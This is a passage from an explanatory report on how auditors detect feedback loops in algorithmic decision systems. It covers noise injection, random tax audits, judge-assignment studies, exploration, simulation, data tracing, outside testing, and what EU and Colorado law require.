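In the example, β might be 0.45 for 10,000 newcomers to the country and 0.15 for 10,000 long-time residents. Suppose everyone would score 30 if nobody acted on the scores, and that feedback is proportional to the score. Newcomers' scores would then climb to 30/(1 − 0.45), or about 55, and long-time residents' scores to about 35. The loop would create a gap of nearly 20 points between groups that would otherwise score the same, but the gap would level off because both values of β are below 1.

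This forecast needs more assumptions than the estimate of β. The noise lets us measure how later scores respond to small changes in today's score, but not the total effect of having a scoring system. If officials inspect everyone who scores at least 70, a 2-point change affects only tenants whose scores are close to 70. Wager and colleagues' more general version of the method can estimate a curve with jumps instead of a single number.

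They piloted this version on about 50,000 records from the logs of a search engine whose classifier was about to be connected more closely to other predictive systems. They added artificial feedback, using half a dozen rules that raised certain inputs after a high prediction, and then simulated five periods with noise. The pilot did not look for a loop in live use. The method recovered the general shape of the feedback, including a jump, even though the rules broke one of its assumptions. In separate simulations, it also gave the right answer when there was no feedback. The pilot is good evidence that engineers could detect a loop of this kind, but it does not show how common such loops are.

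Chamandy, Muralidharan and Wager (2015), in *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale*, also used the estimate to remove feedback from later predictions. In their simulated year of weekly predictions, too little noise made the corrections erratic, and too much made the early predictions poor without a worthwhile gain later.

### Loops that the noise would miss

Noise injection detects a feedback loop only if the noise affects later scores within the period studied. An auditor who compared January's noise with February's scores would miss any effect that took until October to appear. The auditor could compare the same noise with scores from a year later, but by then many unrelated events would have affected the scores, making a weak effect harder to detect.

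An audit that randomly adjusts individual scores can miss a loop that runs through retraining. Wager and colleagues assume that the model stays fixed while the facts it uses about each person change. If the agency retrains its model, an inspection of one tenant alters the formula that scores everyone. Tenants whose scores the audit raised by 2 points and those whose scores it lowered by 2 then experience the same change, so comparing the two groups does not reveal it. To detect this kind of loop, an auditor would have to randomise whole districts, each with its own model.

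Officials also must not see the original scores. If an inspector can look up the score without the noise and act on it, the noise will have no effect, and β will be close to zero even if the loop is strong.

### Random tax audits

Random inspection means checking cases chosen by lottery. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, targets most of its audits at returns that look suspicious, but between 2010 and 2014 it also selected roughly 14,000 returns a year by lottery and checked them almost line by line. Some types of return were more likely to be selected than others, but researchers can correct for this because they know the probabilities.

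Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used data from both targeted and random audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from their name and neighbourhood. They calculated audit rates in two ways, one likely to understate the racial gap and the other to overstate it. Across 148 million returns for 2014, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

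The researchers could find this gap without random audits because the IRS knows whom it audited, but they needed random audits to find out whether the gap reflected differences in how much tax people had failed to report. Targeted audits could not show this on their own, since they reveal the errors only of people the IRS already suspected.

Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low- and middle-income workers. Elzayn and colleagues used 71,878 random audits to compare claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. At every level of underreporting, the IRS had audited Black claimants more often. Black claimants tended to underreport more, but the claimants who underreported the most were disproportionately not Black.

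The random audits also allowed the researchers to test other ways of choosing whom to audit, because they already knew what an audit of each return in the sample would find. The table gives the lower estimates of the racial gap, with the IRS auditing about 1.45 percent of claimants in every case:

| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
|---|---|---|
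| Actual practice in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underreporting of all kinds | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underreporting of all kinds | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The racial gap reverses when the aim is to find unreported tax of every kind rather than just overclaimed credits. Of the returns with the largest overclaims, 80 percent listed a child whom the taxpayer was not entitled to claim, a mistake more common among Black claimants. Of the returns with the largest total underreporting, 86 percent understated business income. Elzayn and colleagues conclude that the disparity stems largely from the IRS's decision to concentrate on credits.

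Prediction errors may add to the gap. A rule based on predicted overclaims produces a gap of 1.75 percentage points, compared with 1.08 for a rule based on actual overclaims. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a parent can claim a child, and the father's identity is missing more often for children on Black taxpayers' returns.

Changing the aim would cost more, because an audit of a claimant with substantial business income costs the IRS about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The researchers estimate, however, that the additional tax found would far exceed the additional cost. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) used random audits from the same years to study income instead of race. It found that more flexible machine-learning classifiers shifted audits from high earners to middle earners, and that standard methods for making models fairer reduced some of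 the differences between income groups but greatly reduced the models' performance.

### A disparity, but not a proven loop

All of these findings could have arisen without a feedback loop. A fixed rule that targeted tax credit claims could produce the same racial gap every year, even if the IRS never looked at earlier audit results. Elzayn and colleagues found similar gaps for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018, but they did not test whether past audits had helped to sustain them.

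The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, identified a possible feedback loop in IRS audits of returns that claim refundable credits. Its report, *IRS Audit Selection Processes for Returns Claiming Refundable Credits* (2024), explains that the IRS conducts these audits by post. When a taxpayer does not reply before a refund is due, the IRS withholds the refund and counts the audit as having found something to change. Between a quarter and just over a third of the audits chosen by its main automated system ended without a reply. The IRS then uses past audit results to plan how many returns of each type to audit.

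Suppose that 20 percent of returns in each of two categories contain an error, and that the IRS audits 1,000 from each. In the first category, 10 percent of taxpayers fail to reply, and in the second, 40 percent do, whether or not their returns are correct. Counting each failure to reply as a change, the IRS would record 280 changes in the first category and 520 in the second. A planner who wanted to avoid bothering honest taxpayers would then order more audits in the second category, which would produce more unanswered letters.

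IRS officials told GAO that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply to audits. They also said that past research had not found large numbers of eligible people among those who did not reply, and that the IRS's figures overstated errors to a similar degree for Black and other taxpayers. If they are right, this loop would do little to widen the racial gap. GAO presented the loop as a risk and recommended that the IRS calculate its results without the unanswered audits. Choosing returns at random would not solve this problem, because a random audit that counts a missing reply as an error also produces a wrong result.

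A more direct test for a loop would be to train two versions of the selection model, one on random audits and one on targeted audits, and compare whom they pick. If the version trained on targeted audits picked more Black taxpayers, the way past audits were chosen would be influencing who is audited next. Repeating the comparison after each retraining would show whether that influence was growing.

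### What the IRS changed

The study first appeared as a working paper in January 2023. That September, IRS commissioner Werfel (2023) told Congress that the agency's own work had confirmed the study's general findings. He promised substantially fewer postal audits of tax credits and said that the IRS had changed how its scoring used information about where children live.

The IRS division that handles most audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit started 86,521 of them in the 2024 fiscal year, down from 183,607 the year before, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS also introduced a new scoring model and planned trials of two machine-learning models, one designed to look for errors in claimants' business expenses.

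Reducing the number of audits does not necessarily make the choice of whom to audit fairer. If the IRS had uniformly cut its 2014 audits of claimants by the same 53 percent, it would have audited 1.41 percent of Black claimants and 0.49 percent of others. The gap in percentage points would have roughly halved, but Black claimants would still have been nearly three times as likely to be audited.

As of May 2025, the IRS had no results on whether the new model had reduced the disparity, and TIGTA criticised the agency for setting no measurable goals. The Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024), which wrote to the Treasury about the problem, had also been unable to tell from the available data whether the changes would work. Hood (2026) reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that audits in general still fall mainly on the richest and the poorest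 taxpayers.

### Strict and lenient judges

Sometimes an institution already makes decisions partly by chance. Chamandy and colleagues compare noise injection to the use of instrumental variables, a standard method in economics for studying such cases. An instrumental variable is something that changes a decision but has no other connection with the outcome. The bail studies described by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan used the near-random choice of judge as the instrument.

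Suppose strict judges detain 50 percent of defendants before trial and lenient judges detain 30 percent. Courts later convict 56 percent of the defendants who saw a strict judge and 53 percent of those who saw a lenient one. Seeing a strict judge therefore raises the detention rate by 20 percentage points and the conviction rate by 3. The estimated effect of detention on conviction is 3/20, or 15 percentage points. This estimate applies only to the fifth of defendants whose detention depends on which judge they see.

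The calculation assumes that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. If a court sends violent cases to its most experienced judge, the comparison will be misleading unless the researchers can adjust for this. The calculation also assumes that judges affect convictions only through detention. If strict judges make the people they release wear tracking devices, and the devices lead to more convictions, the calculation will wrongly count those convictions as effects of detention.

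The usual interpretation also requires that strict judges would detain everyone whom lenient judges would detain. But a judge who is strict overall might be harsher than average with men and more lenient than average with women. That judge might release some women whom a generally more lenient judge would detain, and the 15-point figure would then no longer be an average effect for a clearly defined group. Estimating judges' strictness separately for men and women would reduce the problem, but each estimate would use fewer cases.

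To test a whole loop, researchers would have to follow defendants through to their next risk score. They could calculate the score that a court would give each defendant based on their record two years later, including defendants who were never rearrested. If those who had seen a strict judge scored 1 point higher on average, detention would have raised the later scores of the affected defendants by about 5 points (1/0.2). Comparing only defendants who returned to court could mislead, because detention may affect who returns.

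Randomly assigning cases to judges can also fill in some of the outcomes missing from selectively labeled data. Suppose a group of strict judges and a group of lenient judges are each randomly assigned 1,000 defendants. The strict judges release 500, of whom 80 miss a court date, and the lenient judges release 700, of whom 140 do. The 200 additional releases account for 60 additional missed dates, a rate of 30 percent. The strict judges' records alone can't provide this rate, because they contain no such outcomes for the people those judges detained. A court could compare it with what its risk score predicted for such people.

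### Accepting people the model would reject

A lender or an employer can collect missing outcomes by accepting some people its model would turn down, a practice computer scientists call exploration.

Imagine a lender whose model predicts that only 70 percent of applicants without a local credit history would repay. It loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even at 80 percent and rejects all 4,000 of these applicants each year. If the prediction is wrong, ordinary retraining will never correct it. The lender could instead hold a lottery that gives loans to one in twenty:

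| True repayment rate | Repaid out of 200 loans | Result of the lottery | Result of lending to all 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, as predicted | 140 | loses the profit on 100 repaid loans | loses the profit on 2,000 |
| 90% | 180 | gains the profit on 100 repaid loans | gains the profit on 2,000 |

If 180 people repaid, the 95 percent confidence interval for the repayment rate would run from about 86 to 94 percent, and the lender could safely start lending to the whole group. When retraining its model, the lender should count each lottery loan as 20 cases, for the same reason that Ensign and colleagues corrected police records for the number of patrols. One lottery may not be enough if conditions change quickly, since in Baek and Makhdoumi's model an employer can lose knowledge of a group faster than a few new hires restore it.

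Employers can also explore without a lottery, by giving applicants a bonus that is larger when the model has less data on people like them. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of similar people already interviewed. One applicant has a predicted 25 percent chance of getting the job, based on 400 past interviews, and another has a 20 percent chance, based on 16. The bonuses are 2.5 and 12.5 percentage points, so the employer interviews the second applicant. If the employer interviews 100 more people like the second applicant and still hires 20 percent of them, their bonus shrinks to less than 5 points and the first type of applicant has the higher total.

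In Li, Raymond and Bergman's hiring study, an exploring model of this general kind picked far more Black and Hispanic applicants than the conventional model did. The researchers estimated that it would also have led to about five fewer hires per hundred interviews.

An auditor cannot treat applicants picked by an exploring model as a fair sample of their group, because the model is still more likely to pick those with better predictions. An employer that wanted unbiased figures as well as good recruits could give most of its interviews to the model's picks and a few to applicants chosen by lottery.

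### Who pays for the randomness

Random checks fall mostly on innocent people. If 5 percent of tenants have broken a rule, about 95 of every 100 random inspections will disturb a tenant who hasn't. An inspection may do harm even if it finds nothing. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes the refunds of low-income taxpayers during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to. The average Earned Income Tax Credit was $2,122 in 2014, a lot of money for a poor family to wait for. A tax authority could avoid some of this harm in research audits by paying the refund before the audit.

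An equal chance of inspection also does not mean an equal burden. A wealthy taxpayer can pass an audit letter to an accountant, while someone with little money may struggle to understand it, find the documents or get advice. The burdens of exploration fall differently. A person who gets an additional job interview usually welcomes it, but another applicant loses a place. A borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan ends up with a debt and a worse credit score.

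Noise injection changes each score only slightly, but a slight change can decide a case. With a threshold of 70, a tenant who scores 69 gets an inspection if a coin flip adds 2 points, but not if it subtracts them. Using noise that only lowers scores doesn't solve this if the agency carries out a fixed number of inspections, because sparing one tenant means inspecting another. Adding noise to jail decisions would be much harder to defend, which is a good reason to study the randomness that already exists in how courts assign judges.

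Random audits also raise the problem of consent. Chamandy and colleagues describe injecting the noise "secretly", meaning they withheld the original predictions from other engineering teams. Their example concerned advertisements on search results, where little was at stake for any one person. A benefits agency could tell the public that its scores contain a random element without revealing anyone's draw, but it could not easily make the experiment voluntary. If tenants could opt out of random inspections, those with something to hide would probably do so more often, and the sample would no longer represent all tenants.

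Small groups are the hardest to protect in this way because their estimates are the least precise. In the noise example, a group of 400 tenants would have a confidence interval of about 0.4 on either side of the estimate, so a β of 0.3 would be indistinguishable from zero. Random audits have the same problem. A group that makes up 0.5 percent of taxpayers would receive about 70 of 14,000 random audits a year. If 14 of the 70 found an error, the group's true error rate could plausibly be from 11 to 29 percent.

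Making members of the group five times as likely to be drawn would produce 350 audits and narrow the range to between 16 and 24 percent, but it would put five times the burden on a group that may already face too many checks. Pooling five years of audits, as Elzayn and colleagues did, also produces 350 audits and adds no burden. But a five-year average hides changes from year to year, which an auditor needs to see to tell whether a disparity is growing.

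## Audits by simulation, outside testing and legal duty

Noise injection and random inspection require a running system whose owner agrees to leave some decisions to chance, so they are unavailable to a government still choosing its software or a campaign group that controls no system. Developers can instead simulate a system before they release it, and outsiders can test one by applying to it or using it. Lawmakers can also require developers to check for feedback loops.

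### Simulating many possible futures

She, Biswas and colleagues built a tool for comparing designs before deployment, which they describe in She, Biswas and colleagues (2025), in *FairSense*. The Baltimore simulation compared three forecasting methods in one city. FairSense varies many settings at once to find out which of them matter most for fairness in the long run:

1. The auditor lists the choices that the developer controls, such as the type of model.
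2. The auditor models the surroundings, using data on the people or places involved and a rule for how decisions change them. An uncertain quantity, such as the number of points a borrower loses by defaulting, gets a range of values.
3. The auditor chooses a measure of unfairness, such as the gap in approval rates between two groups.
4. The software simulates each combination of settings many times, because chance can send the same system down different paths.
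5. A regression estimates how much of the variation in unfairness each setting explains.

If F(sₜ) is the unfairness in round t, the tool can report either

maximum increase = max F(sₜ) − F(s₁), or

average increase = mean F(sₜ) − F(s₁).

Suppose the gap between two groups is 2, 3, 7 and 4 points over four rounds. The maximum increase is 5 points and the average increase is 2. Both formulas subtract the starting gap, so a system that starts out very unfair and never changes scores zero. They measure only amplification, so the auditor has to check the original bias separately.

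The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of settings. Ten yes-or-no settings produce 1,024 combinations, but 12 well-chosen ones are enough to include every possible pair of values for any two settings. In the lending study below, a sample of this kind reduced the number of combinations from 768 to 33 and the running time from 2.3 hours to six minutes, with little change in the ranking of the settings.

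### Loans, opioids and police patrols

She and colleagues tried the tool on three systems:

| System | Measure of unfairness | Average change during the simulation | Most influential setting | Variation it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | up 3.2% | Lender's rule | 77% |
| Opioid risk scores | Gap in average score between men and women | from 0.3% to 2.9% | Type of model | 97% |
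| Police patrols | Uneven allocation of hot spots across districts | from 0.7% to 21.5% | Share of crime discovered outside hot spots | 69% |

In the lending study, the approval gap grew less when the lender maximised profit than when it followed equality of opportunity. She and colleagues note that this fits the proof by Liu, Dean and colleagues that a fairness rule can backfire. But equality of opportunity does not aim for equal approval rates, so the approval gap is not a fair test of it. The choice of measure also affected how much profit the lender gave up for fairness. One design did well on both profit and the approval gap, whereas designs that limited the gap in credit scores tended to lose some profit.

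The opioid study concerns software such as NarxCare, which American doctors and pharmacists use to judge a patient's risk of addiction. A patient with a high score may get too little pain relief and visit more doctors, which can raise the score again. The simulation of this loop used hospital records and a published risk model, not NarxCare itself. A model built from decision trees widened the gap between men and women more than a neural network did. The score at which doctors became cautious made little difference, so a developer with limited time would do better to compare models than to debate the threshold.

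The policing study generated synthetic crimes with the Bogotá study's method and added the feedback that study lacked. Simulated police discovered 80 to 100 percent of crimes near hot spots and 20 to 50 percent elsewhere. Patrols became less uneven when police discovered more of the crime elsewhere. The results suggest that a police force should find out how much crime it misses outside the hot spots. A force cannot use them to choose which software to buy, because all 105 combinations used the same forecasting model and number of hot spots.

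### How much depends on the assumed surroundings

She and her colleagues checked their simulations against earlier theory, including the urn model, rather than against real outcomes. Checking against real outcomes would require running a live system under every combination of settings, which they call extremely challenging and ethically questionable. The agreement with theory suggests that the software works as intended, but it is weak evidence about real policing, because both the simulations and the urn model assume that police discover more crime where they patrol.

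They also argue that the auditor does not need an accurate model of the surroundings, since anything uncertain can become another setting. This works if the auditor knows how a loop operates but not how strong it is, but it does not help with a mechanism that nobody thought to include. For example, the policing simulation fixes the list of crimes in advance, so patrols cannot deter any, whatever range of discovery rates the auditor tries. In the Los Angeles trial, patrols apparently did deter some crimes.

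Even for a known mechanism, the ranking of factors depends on the range of values the auditor tries. Suppose changing the lender's rule moves the approval gap by 6 points, and each point of penalty for a default moves it by 0.1. If the auditor tries penalties of 20 and 40 points, the lender's rule explains 90 percent of the variation. If the auditor tries 20 and 140, the penalty explains 80 percent. In the lending study, the penalty ranged from 16 to 40 points, compared with the 150 that Liu and colleagues had assumed, and explained only 1.4 percent of the variation by itself.

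A simulation is therefore more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting how large a disparity will become. She and her colleagues suggest monitoring the system after deployment and correcting the model of its surroundings when it doesn't match what is observed.

### Tracing labels back to decisions

The owner of a running system can record how its decisions turn into data. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, use the term "decision–action lineage" for an auditable chain from the source data, through a decision and its effects, to the new data that result. An auditor looking for feedback mainly needs the end of this chain, because it shows which labels resulted from the system's own past decisions.

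Suppose a benefits agency has scored 10,000 tenants. Inspectors open all 1,000 files with high scores and find 100 violations. They also open 300 of the other 9,000 files, chosen by lottery, and find 12. A database that stores only the results shows 112 violations in 1,300 files, or 8.6 percent. If each result includes the reason for the inspection, the agency has better options:

| Treatment of the labels | Estimated violation rate |
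|---|---|
| Separate them by reason for inspection | 10% for high scores, 4% for the rest |
| Weight each lottery file as 30 tenants | 4.6% overall |
| Remove the files selected by score | 4% overall |

The weighted figure is the best estimate for all 10,000 tenants. Removing the files selected by score discards most of the data and gives a figure that is slightly too low, because the lottery left out the tenants with high scores. Removal would give an unbiased estimate if the lottery covered everybody.

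To do any of this, the agency has to store several facts with every result:

- the score, the version of the model and the threshold at the time
- the reason for the inspection (a score, a tip-off, a lottery or an official's own choice) and the chance of selection, if known
- whether the inspector saw the score, and how thorough the check was
- every data set and model that later used the result

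The last item matters because deleting a label from a database does not remove its influence on a model trained on it, so the agency would have to retrain the model. The information also has to stay with the records when they leave the agency. If a tax office bases a mark on an inspection without referring to that inspection, the agency could mistake the mark for independent evidence.

Such records can do harm themselves. If inspectors could consult a permanent log of who came under suspicion and why, it could become something like the Dutch tax authority's fraud blacklist. The agency could limit access to auditors.

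Tracing also cannot undo changes in people's lives. If a tenant loses a flat and then misses a letter, a record of the missed letter is accurate. Good records might connect it to the agency's decision to stop a payment, but no weighting of the data would show what the tenant would have done if the payment had continued.

### Testing from outside

An auditor without access to a system's inner workings can still test it by submitting pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in a name or another sign of group membership, and comparing the replies. A consistent difference in this matched test is good evidence of unequal treatment, but it does not show how the difference arose.

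Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs of job applications, and 22 percent of those from one group and 18 percent of those from the other lead to interview offers. The 4-point gap could come from a rule that has never changed, a feedback loop that has widened the gap from 1 point, or one that has narrowed it from 8. The auditor has to repeat the test with equivalent applications to distinguish between these explanations.

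Repeated audits need large samples to detect change. If the two replies in each pair are independent, the margin of error for the year-to-year change in the gap is about 5 points, so an increase from 4 to 6 points could easily be chance. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 6,000 pairs a year, although fewer may be enough if the same employers answer both applications in a pair.

A widening gap could still have another cause, such as a change in the jobs on offer. The test can also affect the system, because fictitious applicants never turn up for interviews. A platform that retrains on attendance might then rate people with similar CVs as unreliable. Auditors can reduce this risk by declining interview offers promptly and in the same way for both groups.

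Outsiders can test more directly for feedback by creating a small difference and tracking its effects. For example, a tester could open 200 new accounts on a job site and toss a coin to decide whether each one first clicks on an advertisement for a warehouse job or an office job. After that, all the accounts follow the same script and open the top advertisement every day. If the accounts that started with a warehouse job see twice as many warehouse jobs as the others a month later, the first click caused the difference. This resembles noise injection, except that the tester adds the noise to the user's behaviour instead of the score. Because the accounts are scripted, the test doesn't show how real people would respond to the advertisements.

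Browser extensions can measure how people respond to the order of search results. Volunteers install one that randomly reorders some results before they see them. Suppose a result gets 40 percent of the clicks at the top of the page and 25 percent when the extension moves it to second place. Being first rather than second then adds 15 percentage points to its share of clicks. If the site treats clicks as a sign of quality, its ranking helps to produce the evidence that supports it. But a few thousand volunteers will hardly affect the ranking on a site with millions of users, so the experiment cannot show how the site uses their clicks. Volunteers may also search differently from other people.

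### What European law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) sets special rules for "high-risk" systems, including many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare, policing and migration. One of these rules, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, explicitly covers feedback loops. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must remove the risk that biased outputs will influence its later inputs, or reduce that risk "as far as possible". They must also take appropriate measures against any loops that remain.

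*Article 10* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that are likely to harm people's safety or rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs. Developers must then take steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. If a system involves no training, these requirements apply only to its test data.

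These duties may miss some feedback loops. It is unclear whether a model "continues to learn" if staff refit it by hand once a year. A list that officials revise using past refusals, like the nationality list behind the British visa tool, does not obviously learn. The duty in Article 15 also concerns how developers build a system, while a loop may depend on how an agency uses it.

Deman's student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), also criticises the Act's wording, because the Act does not define "bias" and "as far as possible" gives developers no clear standard. Deman also argues that Article 10 deals mainly with data before release and offers little against bias that emerges later. The Act does require developers to monitor their systems after release but, according to a recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this monitoring should not cover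 sensitive operational data held by police. An auditor might need that data to find a feedback loop in predictive policing.

Companies may also delete records too soon. The Act requires them to keep the logs of a high-risk system for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A company that kept them for only six months could not trace a loop that runs through yearly retraining.

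### Dates and access to sensitive data

As of December 2026, the duties in Articles 10 and 15 do not yet apply. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national oversight.

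Systems already in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and whether routine retraining counts as such a change is debatable. High-risk systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A welfare model introduced in 2026 could therefore be retrained several times before it has to comply.

The amending law also makes it easier to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they cannot detect or correct a bias without it. The European Parliament and Council extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems, but did not require them to look for bias. The permission took effect when the law came into force, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*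 (2026) dates to 27 July 2026.

The conditions could make it hard to follow a loop over time. An organisation must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, even though a loop may bring the bias back. Deman notes that continuous monitoring makes it difficult to say when a bias has been corrected. The organisation also must not give other parties access to the data, which could rule out an independent auditor. National equality bodies can obtain documents about a system through the authority that supervises the market, but a charity or a researcher has no such power under this provision.

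### Limits on predicting individual crime

Since February 2025, the Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban applies whether or not anyone proves that a feedback loop exists.

The word "solely" limits the ban. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. A European version of Chicago's list would be a borderline case, because Chicago's list scored people from records that included their past arrests. The ban also concerns predictions about individuals, so it does not cover software that only forecasts where burglaries will happen. The high-risk police uses in the Act are mostly about individuals too, so a crime map may fall outside both the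 ban and the duties on feedback loops.

### Colorado's narrower law

In 2024, Colorado passed a law requiring developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments, but it repealed these requirements before they took effect. The assessments could have revealed a growing gap if companies had measured the same disparity each year.

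In May 2026 the state replaced that law with one that drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law also drops the annual assessments but still requires companies to disclose their use of automated systems in important decisions and keep records. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

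Colorado's law will start almost a year before the European duties, but it focuses on individual decisions. Someone who learns that software influenced a refusal may be able to challenge it, yet one refusal cannot reveal a pattern that builds up over thousands of cases. The attorney general's department has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber considers this policy too vague for businesses to rely on and wants at least another twelve months. The policy offers little protection against feedback loops, because they usually arise unintentionally.

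### Choosing a method

Article 15 tells the European Commission to encourage better ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but it does not prescribe a test for feedback loops. The available methods differ in the access they need and the part of a loop they can detect:

| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | Main cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | Live scores | A person's score affecting their later scores | Some worse decisions | Retraining, unless whole districts get different models |
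| Random inspection | Power to select cases | Records skewed by targeted checks | Burden on innocent people | Whether earlier checks changed behaviour |
| Accepting some people the model would reject | Control of decisions | Errors hidden by selective labels | Bad loans or hires | How acceptance itself changes people |
| Comparing strict and lenient judges | Case records over several years | Decisions that change later outcomes | Time and data collection | Cases on which all judges agree |
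| Simulation | A design and data on its surroundings | Possible loops of any type the auditor models | Expertise and computing time | Mechanisms left out of the model |
| Data tracing | Detailed internal records | Results that return as training data | Record-keeping and privacy risks | What people would otherwise have done |
| Repeated matched applications | Ability to apply | Growth in unequal treatment | Thousands of applications | The cause of the growth |
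| Test accounts | Ordinary use of a site | Clicks that change what a user later sees | Running the accounts | How real people respond |
| Browser extensions | Consenting volunteers | A site's influence on its users | Recruiting volunteers | How the site uses their responses |

Auditors can fill some of these gaps by combining methods. A benefits agency might simulate a system before buying it and find that the result depends mostly on how many violations go unnoticed among tenants with low scores. The agency could then measure that number by checking a small group of these tenants chosen by lottery. Outsiders have fewer options. A charity that used matched applications to find a widening gap would still need the company's cooperation, a court order or a regulator's help to learn whether the company's own past decisions had caused it.
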